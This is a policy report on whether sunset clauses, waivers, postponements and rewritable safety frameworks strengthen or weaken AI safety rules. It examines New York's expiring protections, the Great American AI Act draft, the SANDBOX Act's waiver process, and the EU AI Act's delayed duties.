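# Whether sunset clauses and waivers strengthen or hollow out AI safety rules

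## What sunset clauses and waivers are, and what happens when they are used

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A waiver is an official decision that excuses a named person, company, public body or system from a rule that still binds everyone else. Both now appear in laws and bills on artificial intelligence, a field that changes so quickly that lawmakers cannot be sure which rules will still make sense in a few years. Supporters expect the two devices to prompt a review of outdated rules, while critics expect protections to disappear without anyone openly deciding to remove them.

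The first federal bankruptcy statute in the United States, passed in 1800, had a simple sunset clause. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts that Congress set the law to last five years, plus the time until the end of the next session. To keep it beyond that date, Congress would have had to pass it again.

US law bars anyone from exporting grain without an official inspection, but the Secretary of Agriculture may waive that requirement in an emergency, or in other circumstances where doing so would not impair the purposes of the law. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) uses this example to illustrate "little waiver", a limited power to deal with exceptional cases. "Big waiver" is the power to set aside the main provisions of a statute. The US Department of Education used such a power to rework the No Child Left Behind Act, which attached conditions to federal school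 funding. The difference in scale matters for safety rules because an official who can excuse every developer from every test, rather than one hospital from one test during an emergency, can in effect suspend the law.

American lawyers also distinguish waivers from exemptions. In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) uses "waiver" only when Congress has expressly let an agency excuse someone from a rule, and "exemption" when that permission is only implied. This report uses "waiver" for both.

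Temporary laws are much older than the name "sunset", which comes from Colorado. According to the article *Sunset Laws*, the state chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, conceived a law that put regulatory agencies on a timetable for closure, and a Denver lawyer, Craig Barnes, coined the term. Colorado enacted the law in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977 with an act covering 177 agencies (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, *Sunset Staff Report Released*). By 1982, 36 states had some version, with mixed results (McMurtry, *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 2002).

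### Telling the devices apart

A review clause sets a date for evaluating a law, but the law stays in force whatever happens on that date, even if the review is late or never starts. The British government's explanatory notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* describe a review provision as one that requires someone to examine how effective the legislation has been, within a set period or at the end of it. Drafters often put a review clause and a sunset clause in the same act. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) also describes monitoring clauses, which require officials to collect data while the law is in force, and evaluation clauses, which provide for an assessment of whether the whole act has met its policy objectives. These clauses matter because an expiry date alone does not require anyone to collect data or evaluate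 the law.

A law can also have a delayed start. Many British provisions take effect only when a minister makes a commencement order, and some ministers never make one. Lord Norton, in a foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues, gives the example of the Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter but has never come into force. Postponing a duty on AI developers by two years leaves the public without its protection for that time, even though no law has expired and no official has granted a waiver.

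Repealing a law takes a new vote, which can come at any time. Congress repealed the Bankruptcy Act in 1803, two years before the law was due to expire.

A waiver also differs from an agency's decision not to pursue a violation. A waiver makes the conduct lawful for as long as it lasts. If the agency merely declines to act, the violator remains liable, and the agency can change its mind until the legal time limit for bringing a case runs out. As Barron and Rakoff put it, "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way." A developer with a waiver can therefore plan a product without the waived duty, while one that relies on nonenforcement risks a later case. The effect on the public may be the same, since the test does not take place either way.

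Reclassification makes a waiver unnecessary by moving a system out of the category the rule covers. Suppose a law requires tests for "high-risk" hiring software. One program ranks applicants but leaves the final choice to a manager, and an official decides it is not high-risk. The maker then does not have to test the program, and because no waiver was issued, the decision will not appear in a register of waivers.

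### The default on expiry

A sunset clause works mainly through its default on expiry, the legal position that follows if nobody acts before the date. Gersen's analysis treats this default as the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one. Lawmakers can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, but if they do nothing, the temporary law ends and the permanent one continues. This difference matters because blocking a bill almost always takes less effort than passing one. When the first US Congress debated a sunset for a law on import duties, Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single house could block repeal. However, a sunset also allows a single house to block the law's renewal.

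Some sunset clauses take more work to renew than others. In Colorado, the legislature has to pass a bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*. Some British terrorism powers continue if both houses of Parliament approve a short order. In Australia, nearly all legislative instruments, the detailed rules that sit beneath acts of parliament, expire after ten years, though Molloy and colleagues note that exemptions and deferrals are available.

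A saving clause keeps some of a law's effects in force after the law expires. The Bankruptcy Act had one, which allowed officials to finish any bankruptcy proceedings they had already begun. A general provision of the United States Code, *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), preserves penalties and liabilities that people incurred under a temporary federal statute before it expired, unless the statute expressly provides otherwise. If a testing duty expires at the end of June, a company that broke it in May can still face a penalty in September, but a company that releases an untested system in July has not violated the duty.

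### The same clause in two laws

AI safety rules here means duties to test a system, document it, report incidents, keep a human in a position to oversee it, or stop using it. Much of the writing on sunset clauses is about laws that instead give the state a power, such as detaining suspects or collecting communications. Findings about those laws need some adjustment before they apply to safety duties, and two hypothetical statutes show why.

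Two hypothetical laws each have a five-year sunset clause. The Face Scanning Act lets police compare live camera footage with a database of faces, which they could not lawfully do before. The Model Testing Act requires AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Both laws come up for renewal in the same month, but the legislature is occupied with a budget dispute, and neither renewal bill reaches a vote.

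When neither law is renewed, the same sunset clause removes a power in one case and a protection in the other. The police have to stop scanning, which gives people in the street more protection from the state and gives the police a strong reason to lobby for a new bill. Developers may release models without testing them, so the public loses protection, possibly without knowing it, and the companies that used to pay for testing have little reason to ask for the law back.

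Careless renewal also affects the two laws differently. If the legislature extended both by changing only the expiry dates, and no member read any evidence, the police would keep for another five years an intrusive power that lawmakers had promised to re-examine. The testing duty would also stay in force, though perhaps with tests designed for models that nobody sells any more. The danger with a power is therefore habitual renewal, while with a duty it is more often lapse. Waivers differ in the same way. Excusing a developer from a test removes a protection, but excusing the police from a condition on scanning, such as a judge's approval, enlarges a power.

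The effect of a sunset clause in a real statute is rarely simple, because it depends on what the law would be without the expired provision. If police were already scanning faces with no law against it, and an act only required them to get a judge's approval, its expiry would let them continue without approval. One act can also both grant powers and impose duties, so the effect of expiry has to be worked out for each provision.

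The best-known early argument for expiry dates is Alexander Hamilton's defense of the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He argued that the limit would oblige Congress to debate the need for a standing army and vote on it in full view of the electorate. Gersen treats this as the root of the case for temporary laws in general. Hamilton was defending a limit on government power, whereas Colorado's reformers applied expiry dates to regulation. Their law required an agency to show at a public hearing that the public still needed it. If a legislature treats a safety duty in the same way, those who want to keep the duty must prove that it is still needed.

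### Useful review or quiet erosion

On the hopeful view, expiry dates and waiver requests prompt a useful review, in which someone examines new evidence and lawmakers or officials keep, change or drop the rule because of it. According to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause*, the purpose of such a clause is to let Parliament decide on a law's merits again after a fixed period. Molloy and colleagues include artificial intelligence among the fields where science moves too fast, and data are too scarce, for lawmakers to settle the rules permanently. In these fields, they write, a sunset clause combined with a review clause can prompt a reassessment. The argument for waivers is that general rules fit some situations badly. ACUS suggests that agencies let applicants show that they can achieve a rule's purpose in another way.

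The opposing claim is that sunset clauses and waivers quietly erode protection through lapse, routine extension or exemption, without anyone openly deciding the matter on its merits. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) disputes the hopeful view's premise that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *Approach with Caution*, an article on emergency powers, goes further, arguing that without effective reviews, sunset clauses can help exceptional powers become normal. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (2018) warns that waivers can undermine public safety, that insiders may get them more easily than new entrants to a market, and that agencies may keep granting them when they should amend an outdated rule.

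Sunset clauses and waivers could strengthen one AI safety law and hollow out another. Checking the record for a few signs can show which has happened in a given case.

An evaluation completed before the deadline is a necessary but weak sign that a sunset clause is working, because legislators can largely disregard the findings, as Australia's Parliament did. In 2003 Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency powers to question and detain people in terrorism investigations, with a three-year sunset and a parliamentary review. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) describes what followed. Parliament re-enacted the powers and set the next sunset ten years away, although the reviewing committee had recommended no more than five. In 2012 the official monitor of security laws found no scenario, real or hypothetical, that called for detention where other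 means would not work. The monitor also made six recommendations to constrain the regime, and Parliament adopted one. In 2014 Parliament extended the powers again, before the review that was due, and ordered the monitor's successor to carry out another.

Comparing the text of a law before and after renewal shows whether legislators changed it and in which direction. An extension without changes does not prove neglect, since a careful review may find nothing to alter, but there should then be a published evaluation that reaches this conclusion and a debate that refers to it. A renewal can meet the formal requirements of a sunset clause without any debate. PSA Parliaments reported in *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) that this happened in the House of Commons on 31 October 2016, when members approved an order continuing the Home Secretary's power to restrict terrorism suspects.

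A sunset clause puts real pressure on lawmakers only if they believe the law will expire unless they act. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, concludes that such laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice, and that otherwise the dates become symbolic. For a safety duty, a credible threat of expiry also has a drawback, because it gives an advantage to anyone who would benefit if lawmakers did nothing.

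The signs for waivers are easier to check, at least where an agency keeps records. ACUS recommends that agencies set standards for granting waivers, treat similar applicants alike, announce how long each waiver lasts, and publish written reasons as far as privacy and similar concerns allow. It also advises an agency that has approved many similar waivers to consider revising the rule. An agency that responds to a buildup of requests by publicly rewriting the requirement has used the waivers as evidence about the rule. If waivers instead accumulate for years while the requirement stays unchanged, companies are following a different rule from the published one.

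The last thing to look for is a loss of protection without a vote. A law's expiry alone does not show this. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws in a study of Israel's parliament expired, but a legislature may let a law expire because it has looked at the results and no longer wants the law. Hearings, a failed renewal bill or a minister's published reasons would point to such a decision. If a testing duty ends while the renewal bill sits in a committee that never meets, or an official narrows the definition of the systems the duty covers, the public loses protection without any lawmaker having to vote for it.

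## Expiry dates and waivers in AI laws and bills

By late 2026, lawmakers in the United States had written expiry dates into AI measures. Some of these dates end a protection, while others end a federal ban on state protections and so return power to the states. Waivers appear mostly in bills that Congress has not passed. The European Union has kept its main AI duties but agreed to start them later. The table shows what happens in each case if nobody acts.

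| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Time limit | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York limit on replacing state workers with AI | Law | Ends July 2028 | The state may replace workers with AI |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Senate removed it from a 2025 budget bill | Ten years, later five | States would have regained their power to regulate |
| Great American AI Act: preemption of state law | Discussion draft | Ends three years after enactment | States regain power over model development |
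| Great American AI Act: powers of the federal AI safety body | Discussion draft | End three years after enactment | The body loses its powers |
| SANDBOX Act waivers | Bill | Two years, renewable up to ten | The rule binds the company again |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Law, with a delay agreed in 2026 | Start moves from August 2026 to December 2027 | The duties begin on the new date |
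| Frontier developers' own safety frameworks | Law in California and New York | None | The framework stays as the company last wrote it |

### Protections that expire

Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in late 2024 to sign a law on how New York's state agencies use AI, but only after a last-minute deal changed two of its protections. According to Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024), a policy that restricts the state from replacing workers with AI will end in July 2028, and agencies will not have to test how a system might undermine New Yorkers' civil liberties before they deploy it.

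The expiry date was therefore a concession to get the bill signed. In the textbook case for sunset clauses, lawmakers choose a date because they expect to know more by then. This date had a different origin, although a serious review in 2028 is still possible. Supporters of a protection might accept a sunset because the worker policy will last at least three and a half years, while the testing duty never took effect. But keeping the policy after July 2028 will require a new bill and another governor's signature, while anyone who wants the state to be free to automate those jobs can wait for the policy to expire.

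In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft for comment. They had not yet formally introduced it. The draft would give legal standing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of the new safety rules. It would also terminate CAISI's authorities three years after enactment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

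Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI, and would face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. If CAISI's powers expired before these duties did, companies would have to send reports to an office that could do little with them and hire auditors that nobody could license.

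Congress would at least have evidence to review before the deadline. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with state laws, the first audits would be due within a year of enactment and later ones every six months. That makes about five rounds by the third anniversary. From January 2028, CAISI's director would also recommend each year whether to update the key definitions. This is more evidence than most temporary laws produce, but legislators may not use it.

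### Limits on state law that expire

A preemption clause is a federal provision that displaces state laws on the same subject. If it expires, the states regain the power to make and enforce those laws, so a sunset clause on preemption can increase protection, whereas sunset clauses usually reduce it.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The proposed moratorium covered state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy. The House passed it as part of a large budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save it by tying it to $42 billion in broadband funding, according to *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025). A compromise would have cut the term to five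 years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The moratorium had an end date from the start, and it failed even after its term was halved to five years. An end date offers little reassurance in this field partly because AI changes so quickly. Several generations of AI systems could come and go in five years without any state being able to regulate them.

The Great American AI Act draft has a shorter term and a narrower scope. For three years, it would bar states from passing or enforcing laws that "specifically" regulate the development of an AI model. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and general laws on civil rights, privacy or product liability would stay in force. The line between development and use is not always clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would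 probably survive, but one that requires developers to change how they train or test the underlying model might not.

The sponsors and outside readers also describe the draft's effect on existing state laws differently. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, states that the draft would "federalize" three frontier model safety measures, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, by making similar duties national and letting state attorneys general enforce them. The FAQ uses "preempt" for other measures, such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call points out that the draft makes no such distinction.

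Trahan's office says the three-year limit would force Congress to "remain engaged" and to take account of new case law and changes in the technology. This makes some sense, because AI companies that prefer one national rule to fifty would have to ask for the renewal. In New York that burden falls on the workers who benefit from the rule, whereas under the federal draft it would fall on an industry with money and lobbyists, so Congress would be unlikely to forget the date. But the companies might also persuade Congress to change only the date.

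Critics of the draft object to preempting state laws even for three years. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". He thinks the draft turns the minimum that states now require into a maximum, just when new harms are appearing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. A sunset does not answer either point. It limits how long states have to wait, but a harm that appeared in the first year would still go unaddressed until Congress acted or the three years ended. States might not be ready even then, since a state that had dissolved its enforcement team would have to build a new one.

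If both of the draft's sunsets took effect, states would regain their power to regulate model development at the same time as CAISI's authorities lapsed. But Congress could extend preemption and still let CAISI's authorities lapse. States then could not regulate model development, and the federal office meant to replace them would have no power to do so.

Senators have meanwhile worked on a separate bill. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report that their draft would create a duty of care for AI developers, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. No text had appeared by then, so it was unclear whether the override would expire. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

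### How a SANDBOX Act waiver would work

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, two months after the moratorium failed, and it was still a bill a year later. It would create a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited program in which companies can test products with some rules relaxed. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and does not regulate any industry, would run it. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the bill, gives the full procedure.

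The program would cover nearly every kind of federal agency rule, along with guidance and similar documents. It would not allow anyone to set aside a statute. However, many statutes outline a duty and order an agency to write the detailed rule, and the bill expressly covers these rules. Waiving one could remove most of the statute's practical effect, which brings the program close to what Barron and Rakoff call "big waiver."

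Suppose a company wants to use AI to fly delivery drones, but a federal rule assumes a human operator. The company applies to OSTP's director, naming each rule it wants waived, listing the foreseeable risks, explaining how it will reduce them, and arguing that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. Under the bill, those benefits can include jobs, innovation and the company's own efficiency, as well as benefits to consumers.

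The application and the agency's review cover three kinds of risk, and the bill defines two of them narrowly. A "health and safety risk" must be "likely to cause" death, injury or serious harm to health. "Economic damage" must involve tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. Read literally, the first definition leaves out a small chance of a very large disaster, the kind of danger that frontier safety laws address. The second would make it hard to count a faulty system's wrongful refusal of a loan as economic damage. The third kind of risk, unfair or deceptive trade practices, might cover some of these cases but not all.

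The director has 14 days to pass the application to each agency whose rules are involved. An agency then has 90 days to approve or deny it, and may ask for one 30-day extension. An agency that refuses must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why it could not approve part of the request or a safer version of it. If the agency misses the deadline, the director "shall presume" that it does not object and may go ahead. An understaffed agency that never examined the application could therefore lose its say over a safety rule about three and a half months after the application arrived at the White House.

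If the agency refuses a waiver, the company can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns. If the director decides that it does, the waiver goes ahead over the agency's objection. The bill lets applicants and others challenge agency decisions, renewals and revocations in court as final agency action. It does not list the director's ruling on an appeal, though a court might find another way to review it.

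Before the drones fly, the company, the director and the agency must sign an agreement that sets out how the company will limit the risks. The company must report any harmful incident within 72 hours and tell consumers on a public website that it is in the program. The government cannot enforce the waived rule against the company while the company keeps to the agreement, but customers keep their existing right to sue for damages.

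A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for ten years in all. The first decision requires at least some weighing of risks and benefits, but renewals require hardly any. The director "shall grant" a renewal unless the facts have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and failed to fix the breach. The agency that wrote the rule has no vote. The company's final report on its first two years and its notice that it wants a renewal are both due 30 days before the term ends, so the director could have as little as a month to study the results before deciding. Because approval is the default, a trial that produced no useful information would continue as easily as one that went well.

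The director could also apply for a waiver if the director thinks it would advance AI in the United States. If an agency refused, the director would decide whether the refusal should stand, and so would rule on their own application. The director would publish any such waiver, and anyone could apply to use it on the same terms after signing an agreement. This part of the bill reaches further than the case of a single drone company, because it could suspend a rule for a whole industry.

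Each year the director would report to Congress on the waivers, the people they affected, and any benefits and harms. The director would also send a "special message" recommending rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. A resolution to carry out those recommendations would move quickly, because a House committee would lose control of it after ten legislative days, the House would debate it for two hours, and senators could not filibuster the motion to take it up. The stated subject of the message is rules that companies did without, though nothing prevents the director from proposing stricter wording for a rule.

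The whole program would end 12 years after it began. As with the expiry date on preemption, the rules would return if lawmakers did nothing. The bill has no saving clause to keep waivers in force after that date.

### The arguments over the SANDBOX Act

Supporters start with rules that fit AI badly. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that the Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport regulations that assume a human at the controls, which could slow the arrival of autonomous cars, ships and drones. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the duty of lenders to explain why they refused someone credit, because it is hard to understand how some AI models work. A requirement for a driver's seat may serve no purpose in a vehicle with no driver, but a refused borrower has as much reason to want an explanation from a machine as from a bank clerk. It may even be an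 advantage of the credit rule that it makes opaque models harder for lenders to use.

A sandbox could in principle tell such cases apart. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the bill offers a systematic way to find out which regulations serve the public and which only slow progress, and that Congress could use the data to change the law safely. The Cato Institute describes a bargain in which companies get relief from enforcement and the government gets oversight and evidence. Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* adds the political argument that total and permanent deregulation is often unpopular. It also presents the bill as a federal version of an approach Utah already uses.

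In an opening statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Cruz*, the senator said that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass" and that people who build or use AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else." This is true of statutes, private lawsuits and every rule that a waiver does not mention, but not of the waived rule, because the program is meant to free one company from a rule that binds its competitors.

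Opponents doubt that the bill is about testing. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026 by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. The breadth of the rules it covers, the director's power to apply for waivers and the fast route to repeal give this charge some support. Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, attacks the director's power to override agencies and the 90-day deadline. It describes waivers after the deadline as automatic, which is a slight overstatement. The director "may proceed" and so could still refuse, but would seldom have reason to, because the program exists to encourage AI development.

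The length of the waivers draws criticism from several directions. A coalition letter that the Writers Guild of America West published objects that a decade is far more time than any pilot could need. Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, comes to a similar view from the other side of the debate. Nabil supports AI sandboxes and writes for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, yet finds the waivers "overly broad and excessively long". Most sandboxes for financial technology limit testing to between six months and two years, and Nabil recommends one to two years for AI. (Nabil gives the bill's maximum as twelve years, but that is the life of the program. A single waiver can last ten.)

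Nabil mainly objects that the bill is poorly designed for learning. Its stated purposes are products, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, and do not include better regulation. It sets no clear criteria for choosing participants, and its annual reports and resolutions are too slow and too political to feed results back into agency rules. Nabil would prefer separate sandboxes under the regulators who know each industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, and wants the findings to lead to changes for every company in the same position.

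Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, fears that a White House office that exempts individual businesses would end up dispensing political favors. The director's own waivers would partly address this concern, since any company could apply to use them. But they would also reduce protection more, because they would spread the exemption across the industry.

A more serious weakness is the evidence the trials would produce. Participants write their own reports on benefits and harms, and the bill requires no independent evaluation or comparison with similar companies that still follow the rule. The bill also treats safe operation without a rule as a reason to repeal that rule, although a small trial can easily miss a rare harm. If a product seriously injures one user in 10,000, a sandbox trial with 2,000 users has about an 82 percent chance of ending without a serious injury. If Congress then repealed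 the rule and ten million people used the product, about a thousand of them would be seriously injured.

Alongside Cruz's bill, a smaller AI sandbox proposal has advanced in the CLARITY Act, a financial regulation bill before the Senate in 2026. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter to Congress Opposing “AI Sandbox” Provision in CLARITY Act* (2026) warns that companies could seek exemptions from consumer safety laws merely by declaring themselves small businesses testing an "innovative" technology. In September a wider group of civil rights and technology organizations also wrote to Senate leaders, according to Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026).

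### Exemptions that serve safety

Relief from a rule can also make people safer if the rule stands in the way of a precaution. Competition law can do this, because companies that exchange information, even about a common threat, may risk an antitrust case. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes that risk for companies that warn each other about cyberattacks. The law is temporary, and the Great American AI Act draft would extend it through fiscal year 2035. Roll Call reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long renewal. Those objections don't concern the sharing of warnings, but a lapse would still end the companies' legal protection.

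European data protection law raises a similar problem. To find out whether a hiring system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need data on ethnicity, which the law tightly restricts. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the EU's AI Act to let companies process such data, with safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The exemption would weaken privacy protection to strengthen protection against discrimination, so counting exemptions is a poor measure of whether a law has become weaker.

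### Postponed duties in the European Union

The same package of amendments delays much of the AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Its requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing, hiring and critical infrastructure, were due to start in August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move that date to December 2027, and the date for AI in products such as machinery and toys to August 2028. The agreement still needed formal adoption when *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* described it.

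For 16 months, the postponement has the same effect on someone applying for a job through an AI system as giving every employer a waiver. But unlike a sunset, a postponement makes the protection the default, because the duties begin on the new date unless those who want a further delay win another vote.

The Commission wanted the delay because member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies that the law relies on, and the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. It had therefore wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The argument is reasonable because a company cannot easily prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. But the delay also rewards governments and standards bodies for preparing slowly, and the people harmed by the delay had no part in causing it.

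The process was incomplete as a review. The Commission held several consultations, including one round that drew 718 responses and another that drew 513, but it did not carry out a full impact assessment. It argued that the changes were technical and offered no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. It estimated that businesses and public bodies would save roughly €297 million to €433 million, but did not estimate the harm that the duties might have prevented during the delay. The European Consumer Organization said the final deal would make the digital environment less safe and open dangerous loopholes.

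Some of the other changes have no end date. The agreement takes industrial machinery out of the AI Act because product safety laws already cover it, and it gives some smaller companies lighter obligations. It also adds protection by banning AI-generated sexual images of children and nude images of real people who have not consented.

The Commission also originally proposed dropping a registration requirement in the AI Act, which it considered a needless burden. A company whose system operates in a high-risk area can conclude that the system is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task, but the Act requires the company to register the system in an EU database. Without registration, regulators and researchers would find it much harder to learn how many companies had decided their systems were not high-risk, or whether they were right.

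### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

American laws on frontier models leave much of the detail to the companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will recognize and reduce catastrophic risks. Illinois's SB 315, which awaited the governor's signature in June 2026, and the draft Great American AI Act would do the same. The draft would require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that these terms closely track the state laws.

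A developer that finds its framework too demanding can change it. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A new model comes close to that line, and a competitor has just released something similar. The company redefines "substantial help", releases the model and publishes the new wording three weeks later. If the law allows the change, the company has not broken its framework, because the framework now permits the release. Unlike a SANDBOX Act waiver, the change needs no official's approval and has no time limit.

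Methods for testing models change quickly, and a company that had to ask permission for every revision might keep using an outdated test or promise very little in the first place. Publishing each revision lets journalists, competitors and regulators compare the old version with the new one. But they learn that a safeguard has changed only after the fact, and publication alone does not stop a company from weakening it.

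The Great American AI Act draft would have licensed outside auditors assess whether a developer's framework is adequate to deal with catastrophic risks and whether the developer follows it. CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. A company could still rewrite its promises, but an auditor would have to say whether the new ones were good enough. How long these audits lasted would depend on whether Congress renewed CAISI's powers after three years.

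## Theoretical arguments about temporary rules and waivers

Supporters of the three-year limits in the Great American AI Act draft expect Congress to know more about AI by the third year and to act on what it has learned. Their reasoning, which Gersen sets out for temporary laws in general, has three premises, each of which can be false: lawmakers who regulate a new risk start with poor information, their information improves with time, and an expiry date makes them use it.

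### From poor information to a better rule

Early rules are often wrong because nobody has much data yet. Gersen adds that people tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can picture it, so a vivid disaster can lead the public to demand, and politicians to pass, a stricter law than the risk justifies. A temporary law lets a legislature respond at once without committing itself for decades, so Gersen would make temporary laws the usual choice for new risks.

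Kysar replies that people also underreact to new dangers. They dislike giving up what they have, so once a product is in common use, a ban can look like the new risk. They also weigh a loss today more heavily than an equal harm later. Lawmakers fought for decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. An AI product that gains millions of users before anyone proposes a rule for it resembles those cases at least as much as it resembles a plane crash. If so, the first rule is more likely to be too weak than too strict, and letting it expire would remove what little protection people had.

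The premise that information improves over time is safer, although better information helps most with questions that have a right answer. Five years of research can show whether a test predicts that a model will help someone build a weapon, but it cannot settle how much privacy people should give up for safety.

A temporary law can also distort the evidence about its own effects. Gersen points out that companies may put off costly changes if they expect a rule to lapse. Suppose a three-year law requires developers to monitor their systems for dangerous failures. A company that expects the law to expire might assign two employees to the job instead of building a proper monitoring system. The results would look poor, and Congress might drop a duty that would have worked if companies had believed it would last. Assigning the duty to developers at random, as some legal scholars have proposed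 for rules in general, would allow a fairer comparison but would not remove this distortion. Gersen concludes that temporary laws produce better information when the useful findings come from outside sources, such as scientific research, than when lawmakers want to see how companies react to the law itself.

Some policies also fail if people cannot rely on them. Kysar gives the example of Social Security, the US public pension system, which could hardly work if workers thought it might end in ten years. Private auditors under the draft Great American AI Act would face a milder version of this problem, because they would have to hire and train specialists for a market that might disappear after three years.

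Gersen also expects temporary laws to make lobbyists more honest. Companies usually know more about their products than legislators do, and they have reasons to hide bad news. If companies must seek renewal in a few years, legislators can punish them for misleading claims. Start-up investors use a similar method when they pay out money in stages and keep the option to stop.

Gersen's own case study gives little support to the idea that the prospect of renewal encourages candor. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, insurers asked the federal government to share the cost of future attacks. They told Congress that terrorism, unlike hurricanes and earthquakes, was too unpredictable to insure. But the industry had already spent years seeking similar federal help with natural disasters, which received little emphasis in the hearings. By April 2002, more than a dozen firms were selling terrorism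 insurance, at much lower prices than earlier in the year. Congress still passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act late that year, with a three-year term. Gersen calls the failure to produce full candor "something of an embarrassment" for this part of the theory. The expiry date may have helped later, since Congress renewed the program in 2005 with higher thresholds for federal help and another sunset.

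The premise that lawmakers will use better information is the weakest of the three, and Gersen concedes that they may ignore it. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it made extensive changes to the Superfund law on toxic waste when it reauthorized the program in 1986. Gersen's only evidence is examples like these, which show that lawmakers don't renew everything automatically but don't reliably follow the evidence either.

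Kysar adds that lawmakers can act on new information without a sunset. In 1993 Congress wrote into law a ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV. It removed the ban from the statute in 2008, after scientists came to agree that such travel posed little health risk. But that took fifteen years, whereas a five-year sunset would have ended the ban in 1998 unless Congress had voted to renew it.

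### Lobbying and haste at renewal

Kysar's main objection to temporary laws is that legislators can trade each renewal for campaign contributions or other support from groups that want the law to continue. Legislators could also threaten to repeal a permanent law, but that threat is weaker because they would have to pass a bill to carry it out, whereas a temporary law expires if they do nothing.

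Most of the evidence comes from temporary tax breaks. One lobbyist described promising clients a fight for a permanent extension, warning them that they would be lucky to get even six months, and then getting them a year. The grateful clients would hire the lobbyist again. Asked why Congress did not make such provisions permanent, one member answered, "I'd lose all my friends!" Congress had been renewing a tax credit for research for nearly three decades when President Obama's 2011 budget proposed making it permanent. Senate Republicans wrote to ask for an extension and improvements instead.

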